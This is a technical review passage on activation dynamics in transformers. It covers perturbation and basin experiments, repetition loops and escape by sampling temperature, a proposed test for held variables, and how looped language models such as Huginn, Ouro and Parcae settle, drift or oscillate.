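Another group of experiments pushes a model's activations and follows them through later layers, often at a single token. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, took an activation x from ordinary text and rotated it towards another direction u, keeping its length the same:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

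Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The researchers passed the whole circle of states through several layers and measured how quickly the output changed with θ. Where the output changes slowly, the layers keep neighbouring states relatively close together. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, natural activations lay in these slow regions, which the researchers call basins. A barrier of faster change usually separated two natural activations. Artificial activations with the same averages and covariances as natural ones mostly shared one basin.

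The artificial activations also tended to shrink at first, whereas natural ones grow from layer to layer. After more layers, the growth of the artificial activations approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves artificial activations towards regions where natural ones occur.

The word "basin" is slightly misleading, because the measure is relative. If a small disturbance grows by 20% near a natural activation but triples elsewhere, the activation counts as lying in a basin even though the disturbance grows. This may be why other results seem to disagree. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, found that attention and feedforward layers amplify small disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connections counteract this. Farid found that training makes each layer of Pythia models stretch disturbances more.

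*Transformer Dynamics* moved activations much farther. The experiment reduced the paths that activations take through Llama 3.1 8B to two principal components, placed the state at various points in that plane, and let the remaining layers run. The state generally returned towards its usual path when it was moved at a middle layer, but often ended up far away when it was moved at the first layer. Recovery was even worse near the last layer, where few layers remain to correct the state.

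To place the state at a new point, the experiment rebuilt the activation from two components and an average. This discarded everything specific to the text in the other 4,094 dimensions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of moving the state within the plane. The paper acknowledges that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

### Why returning is different from remembering

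Suppose each layer moves a state h a fifth of the way towards a target c that depends on the text:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + 0.2 (c − h(ℓ))

After 15 layers, only 3.5% of a push remains. The system corrects errors well but has no memory of its own, because at the next token a new state starts at the first layer and moves towards a new target. If c is the same as before, the model has recomputed it from the text.

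If activations robustly returned after pushes in every direction, that would be evidence against a held graded value, since pushes along the value's manifold should last. Returning to one of several basins could preserve a choice between a few options, but only if the next token started in the same basin. Real transformer layers also differ from one another, so even a basin that spans ten layers isn't a set of resting states under one repeatedly applied rule.

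Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and pushed its activations into a basin associated with refusing requests, but only at the first token of its response. The model refused, and its activations at later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin. The effect of the push may have lasted through the cache, but a simpler explanation is that the model kept refusing because the text already contained the first words of a refusal. Forcing it to continue with the words of its original answer would distinguish these explanations.

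### Loops in generated text

When a model generates text, its output becomes part of its next input, so small changes can build up. Jaca and colleagues slightly altered the vectors representing a prompt and found that the resulting texts diverged in sudden jumps. One would expect this if an alteration has little visible effect until it changes a word, after which the two runs continue from different texts.

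Feedback can also trap the model in a repetition loop, where it repeatedly writes the same phrase and each copy makes another more likely. If we ignore the growing record of past text, the loop behaves like a limit cycle.

Farid treats leaving a loop as a ball escaping from a well. Let Δ be the gap between the model's score for the next word of the loop and its score for the best alternative. The sampling temperature T controls how often the model picks less likely words. With one alternative, the chance of leaving at a given step is

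p = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/T)) ≈ e^(−Δ/T) when Δ is much larger than T

Escapes from loops in GPT-2 and Pythia followed a relation with the same form as the Arrhenius law, which describes how heat helps molecules get over an energy barrier. The gap grew as the loop continued and then levelled off. At T = 1, if the gap grew from 2 to 8, the chance of leaving the loop at each step would fall from 12% to 0.03%.

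Over N steps, an escape becomes likely when N e^(−Δ/T) is about 1, which gives

T ≈ Δ/ln N

For a gap of 8, escaping the loop within 100 steps requires a temperature of about 1.7, while escaping within 10,000 steps requires only about 0.87. Larger models needed higher temperatures to escape the same kind of loop.

Farid tried raising the temperature when a loop began, deleting the text back to the start of the loop, and adjusting the temperature continuously. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the attractor being stored in the context, while these methods act on the sampling. A loop can therefore preserve a phrase for thousands of tokens without a persistent internal state.

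Longer conversations may drift for related reasons. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which Llama-2-70B moved away from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. Each round adds text that the model reads in the next round, so drift like this doesn't require a changing internal mood either.

### A decisive test

No experiment described above combines a hidden value, fixed text, blocked attention and direct pushes. A test that did so could have the following steps:

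1. Choose a graded quantity, such as how pleasant a place is, and find the manifold that represents it. Some of the slow directions in Gemma-2-2B would be reasonable places to look.
2. Set the value by steering the model during a short source passage. Use the same words for every value.
3. Continue with 200 neutral tokens, also the same every time, so that the value can't leak into the text.
4. After 20 neutral tokens, stop all later tokens from attending to the source. In a stricter version, let each later token attend only to itself, the four tokens before it, and the marker that opens the text. Many models direct spare attention to that marker, and it can't contain the value because it comes before the source.
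5. In separate runs that block only the source, push the activation at neutral token 50, either along the manifold or away from it. Use pushes of equal size and several directions away from the manifold, since the hypothalamus experiments tested only one.
6. Decode the value at every later token, and ask a question that depends on it at the end.

The narrow window limits how far information can travel. Each layer can move it forward by at most four tokens, so in a model with 32 layers it can get no more than 128 tokens beyond the point where the window starts. The possible mechanisms then make different predictions:

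| How the value persists | Source blocked | Narrow window | Push along the manifold at token 50 | Push away from the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dynamics hold it | Value remains | Value remains throughout | Later tokens keep the new value | Fades over the next few tokens |
| Each token recomputes it from the source | Value vanishes | Value vanishes | Changes only token 50 | Changes only token 50 |
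| Later tokens read a stored summary | Value remains until the summary is blocked too | Value vanishes within 128 tokens | Lasts only if token 50 holds the summary | Lasts uncorrected if later tokens read it |
| Tokens copy it forward through deeper layers | Value remains for a while | Value vanishes within 128 tokens | Shifts later tokens, only in deeper layers | Fades only if copying filters it out |

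If the value never appears in the neutral text, even with the source visible, the variable was driven and needs no further explanation.

Blocking attention could also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the value, so a control run should block attention to the same number of irrelevant tokens. If a push disappears, the experimenter should also check whether later tokens read the activation it changed. If they didn't, the result would look like error correction in the table's last column.

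An ordinary transformer can't produce the first row's result under the narrow window, because its design limits how far information can travel. The test can still show which of the other mechanisms the transformer uses. The work on boxes, emotions and personas suggests that it will mostly read stored entries when it needs them. The experimenter should also run the test on a recurrent network known to hold a value, leaving out the steps that block attention, to check that the test can detect one.

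## Models that loop their layers

Looped models run the same block of layers several times before they predict a token. They are the closest modern counterpart to a circuit like the fly's compass. No new token arrives between loops, and each loop starts from the state the previous one produced. Fixed points and time constants therefore have their usual meanings, with one loop as the unit of time.

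Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Two ordinary layers first turn the text into a set of vectors, e. A block R of four layers then updates a state s, which starts as random numbers:

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

After the last loop, two more layers turn the state into a prediction. The number of loops varied at random during training and averaged about 32. With 32 loops, the model is effectively 132 layers deep.

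### What reaches the block at every loop

Huginn's block receives the whole prompt again at every loop, through e, whereas a fly standing in the dark gets no information about its heading. Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to an optimisation procedure that needs the data at each step to improve its estimate. If e entered only at the start, the final state would depend on the loop's initial state.

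A loop can settle reliably yet lose all information about the prompt. The rule s ← 0.5s, for example, ends at 0 for every prompt. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) therefore requires a useful fixed point to attract nearby states and also to vary with the input. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) notes that re-supplying the prompt at each step achieves this. For example, the rule s ← 0.5s + 0.5e, where e represents the prompt, ends at e from any starting state.

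Ouro, another looped language model, receives the prompt only once, as the token vectors that form its starting state. Its 24 layers run four times, so the state has to preserve whatever later loops need from the prompt. If the state of such a model settled and still differed between prompts, that would be much better evidence of a held variable. The state would have to include all the tokens, since attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones at every loop.

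Some newer models loop very little because each extra loop adds to the compute needed for training. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model that runs each layer only twice before moving on to the next. Two steps are too few to show whether a state would settle.

### Orbits and steady drifts

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for up to 128 loops and used PCA to plot the path of each token's state. Many paths converged to a point. Others orbited, such as the path for the token "3" in a mathematics question about a three-egg omelette. The path for the word "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction. They call this drift a "slider" and suggest the model could use it to count its loops.

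Restarting the model from different random states produced the same fixed points, orbits and drifts. This suggests that the prompt determines the pattern, and is evidence against the model holding a value from its starting state. An orbit might still preserve a phase set by the starting state, as a limit cycle does, but similar-looking paths don't show whether the phases matched between runs.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured how common these patterns are. On a standard set of school mathematics questions, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. The share rose to 0.14% with the long persona prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their plots. Replacing that prompt with the same number of padding tokens gave 0.05%, so the prompt's length alone doesn't explain the increase.

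These percentages depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye. They counted a token as settled if at least 90% of the states they examined had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final state. Two vectors can meet that threshold while pointing 18° apart, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point. Large orbits are rare, but small ones could be more common than reported.

### Four models, three of which settle

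Blayney and colleagues compared four looped models by measuring how far each layer's output was from its output at the 128th loop. One was a version of Llama to which other researchers had added loops after its original training.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Typical loops in training | Prompt re-supplied? | Behaviour over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
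| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

In the three models that settled, each layer reached its own fixed point. To see why, suppose the block has layers B₁, B₂ and B₃, and that running all three returns the state X to itself. The state after the first layer is Y = B₁(X). Running B₂, B₃ and then B₁ on Y returns Y, so Y is a fixed point of the layers run in that order. A plot of every layer's output would show the state moving around a closed path, but this path isn't a limit cycle of the looped rule, because each layer's output is the same in every loop.

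Small steps between loops don't establish that a state has settled. In Ouro, the change from one loop to the next became small, but the state kept moving away from where it had been. If the step at loop t has length 1/t and always points the same way, the step at loop 100 is only 0.01, but the state still moves another 0.69 by loop 200.

A test for whether a state has settled has to measure distance as well as angle. In some untrained models without re-supply, the state grew so large that each update hardly changed its direction, so cosine similarity made it look settled while it was still moving. *Rotate the Loop* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which updates shrink a state while its direction keeps turning, so the distance between successive states can become small before the direction settles.

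The untrained models also help to explain why Ouro differs from the others. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights, and none of them settled without re-supply. With it, most designs settled, but those with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps remained unstable. Ouro's drift therefore seems to come at least as much from its design as from its training.

The drift also matters for accuracy. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that after eight loops, Ouro's accuracy on mathematics questions had fallen about 20% from its peak. But a state that settles can still give a wrong answer. In the paper's small models trained on addition, one placement of the normalisation steps let the state grow without limit, while another kept it bounded but led it to fixed points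 that gave wrong answers.

### How soon the starting state stops mattering

Part of the settling can be worked out by hand. *Parcae* (2026) splits the update of a looped model into three terms:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + N(h(t), e)

The matrix A carries over part of the old state, B e is the re-supplied prompt, and N contains everything nonlinear that the attention and feedforward layers add. If we leave out N, the size of A's largest eigenvalue, called its spectral radius, sets how quickly the starting state fades. Blayney and colleagues measured a spectral radius of 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama. The time constant is then

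τ = −1/ln 0.48 ≈ 1.4 loops

The slowest-decaying component of the starting state shrinks to 2.5% of its original size after five loops, and to less than a billionth after the 32 loops typical of the model's training.

If the state is a single number h, the rule is h ← 0.48h + e. With e = 1, a run that starts at 10 and another that starts at −10 reach 2.13 and 1.62 after five loops, and 1.93 and 1.92 after ten. Both approach e/(1 − 0.48) = 1.92. If e is 2 instead, both approach 3.85. The final value is steady but doesn't depend on where the run started, so h is a driven variable that would be easy to mistake for a held one. Cutting off e halfway through the loops would show the difference.

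Blayney and colleagues also trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number ρ replaced A. With ρ = 0.25, the state stayed stable far beyond the training maximum of 16 loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the model's predictions became worse. The state grows because each loop adds another copy of the prompt without shrinking what was already there.

### What the linear part leaves out

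The nonlinear term N can change this conclusion completely. Take the rule

h ← 0.48h + 0.8 tanh(h)

The linear carry is still 0.48, but the rule has stable fixed points at 1.34 and −1.34, so it preserves the sign of its starting value indefinitely without input. The spectral radius of A therefore can't rule out a held variable.

A short time constant in the linear carry does not guarantee that the state will settle. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) tested a looped state of eight numbers with a linear carry of 0.368, which on its own gives a time constant of one loop. The rest of the update passed a random mixture of the numbers through a tanh function. The state settled when this part was weak but wandered when it was stronger, and in one example it circulated on a bounded orbit.

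Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained small looped transformers to hold a value through this nonlinear part. Each network had to decide whether a number it received as evidence was positive or negative. In 20% to 80% of trials, depending on the network, the evidence disappeared partway through, so the network had to maintain its decision without it. All 15 networks scored 100% on new trials. This is the clearest example of a held variable in a looped model, though the variable has only two values and the training penalized states that kept changing.

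Networks with the same score maintained the decision differently. Kim trained ten networks from different starting weights under the same conditions, and three had only one stable state. A network with one stable state can't hold a two-way choice forever, so these three presumably kept the decision in a slow transient that lasted as long as the trial.

In five of the ten, strong enough opposing evidence made the fixed point for the old decision merge with a saddle and vanish. If the evidence exceeds the critical level by a small amount ε, the state lingers near the fixed point's former location for a time proportional to 1/√ε, so dividing ε by four doubles the delay. In a short recording, this delay would look like a held decision, even though the fixed point had already gone.

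### A four-state cycle for parity

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, trained a single-layer looped transformer to compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The model looped once for each bit before answering. After training on strings of up to 21 bits, it solved every 40-bit test string.

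To see how the model did this, they gave it the alternating string 0101… and recorded the state at the answer token after each loop. The state nearly repeated every four loops, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 between states four loops apart. They sorted the states into four clusters and found that, after a brief initial period, the model moved through the clusters in a fixed order.

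The model adds its input again at every loop, so this four-loop repetition, which Kaissis and colleagues call a limit cycle, may come from the input. The running parity of the alternating string is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on, which repeats every four bits. If the model takes account of one more bit per loop, its state would repeat every four loops just from following the string. The string 011011… would separate the two explanations, because its running parity repeats every three bits, while a cycle that the model generated by itself would still take four loops.

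Kaissis and colleagues also built a proxy circuit, a simple stand-in for the model's output. It finds the cluster nearest to the final state and looks up that cluster's parity. Although they fitted the proxy only to alternating strings, it was right on every new alternating string and on about 93% of the ordinary 40-bit test strings. This makes a purely internal clock unlikely. After 40 loops, such a clock would be in the same position for every string, so the proxy would always give the same answer and be right only about half the time.

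The state therefore depends on the bits, and the model probably carries partial results from loop to loop, since one pass through a single layer is unlikely to be enough for 40 bits. It would then be holding a value and updating it, like the fly's heading when it turns in the dark. Reversing the stored parity halfway through would test this, since the final answer should also reverse if the model holds the parity.

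### Do looped models count their loops?

Kaissis and colleagues also examined a looped chat model with 328 million parameters. They measured how strongly training examples influenced each loop's contribution to the model's answers to mathematics questions. The influence grew roughly geometrically towards the final loop, which usually accounted for at least half of the total. This pattern held regardless of how many loops the model ran, so they suggest that the model's state contains a loop counter.

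A fading memory could produce the same pattern without a counter. If each loop preserves a fraction r of any earlier change, a change made k loops before the end has rᵏ of its original effect on the answer, and the last loop accounts for 1 − r of the total effect. With r = 0.48, the figure from the retrofitted Llama, that is 52%. Decoding the loop number from the state and then changing it would be a more direct test for a counter.

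### Removing an oscillation

Many looped models oscillate as they settle. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested what these oscillations do in two small models that solve Sudoku puzzles, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). They located fixed points that gave correct solutions and used the Jacobian at each one to separate the slowest oscillation, u, from the rest of the state, e. Close to the fixed point, the two follow

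u(t+1) = S u(t)

e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t)

The oscillation drives the rest of the state through B, but the rest has no effect on the oscillation. In FPRM, u is a single number that changes sign at every step as it shrinks. In HRM, u is a pair of numbers that spirals inwards, typically turning by only about 4° per step.

Park and Rusch ran each model until it was close to its fixed point, then multiplied u by 1, ½ or 0 and left e unchanged. They then let the original model continue without further changes. They had already used the Jacobian to make a prediction for each case, without fitting anything to the later steps.

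For example, suppose a model's state has an oscillating part u and a remainder e, which both start at 1 and update at each step by u ← −0.9u and e ← 0.5e + 0.2u. After ten steps, e has a size of 0.049. If we halve u at the start, e has a size of 0.024, and if we remove u, it has a size of only 0.001. The remainder would settle quickly by itself, but the oscillation keeps disturbing it.

The real models behaved as predicted. Halving the oscillation roughly halved its effect on the rest of the state, and removing it shortened the settling time by about the predicted amount, without changing FPRM's answer. For a mode that shrinks by a factor r per step, the number of steps needed to reach a fraction δ of the starting size is approximately

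T = ln(1/δ)/(−ln r)

A mode with r = 0.9 takes about 44 steps to shrink to 1% of its starting size, while one with r = 0.5 takes about 7. Halving the slower mode at the start saves only about 7 of its 44 steps, because it still shrinks at the same rate. The saving was also modest in the real models, where factoring out the slow mode reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM.

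These oscillations are transient. A push along one of them fades, however slowly, and only r = 1 would preserve it. But they can still help the model reach its answer. In another experiment, Park and Rusch halved the alternating part of every update in FPRM from a chosen step onwards. Final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points when they started before the answer had stabilised, and did not change when they started afterwards.

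As a control, they removed the same amount of movement in a direction that did not oscillate, which lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The uncertainty ranges overlap (0.6 to 13.1 points for the oscillation and 0 to 2.8 for the control), so the experiment is only moderate evidence that the oscillation itself matters. It does show that an intervention's effect depends heavily on its timing.

For the same reason, a settled state reveals little about how the model reached its answer. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that common measurements made after the state has settled, such as whether the model tolerates skipping a loop, carry no information about the earlier computation. In its experiments, 64 looped transformers all had perfect accuracy on problems of lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0% to 100%.

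In Park and Rusch's own design, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), each token's state has a phase that can rotate freely, and this oscillation doesn't affect the output. If a perturbation changes the phase, the change persists because the update doesn't restore any particular phase. By the perturbation test alone, the phase would count as a continuous held variable, even though it has no effect on the answer. A test for useful memory therefore also has to check that changing the value changes what the network does.

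### Which values are held

| Case | Evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Most tokens in Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae | The state settles while the model re-supplies the prompt | Driven steady state |
| Huginn's orbits and drifts | The same patterns appear from different starting states | Probably driven, though an orbit's phase could be held |
| Ouro | The state keeps moving and accuracy falls with extra loops | Passing transient |
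| Kim's decision networks | The decision outlasts the evidence | Held, with two values |
| Parity model | The state follows the running parity of an alternating string | Probably held and updated, but not tested by a push |
| Slow oscillations in FPRM and HRM | Pushes fade at the predicted rate | Passing transient |
| Phase in QRR | Pushes last but don't affect the output | Held, but unused |

None of these classifications extends to the next token. Huginn, for example, normally starts each new token from fresh random numbers. When Geiping and colleagues instead started each token from the previous token's final state, Huginn needed one or two fewer loops to settle, on average. This is about what one would expect if the old state served mainly as a better starting guess, which the loops then replaced with a state determined by the new prompt.
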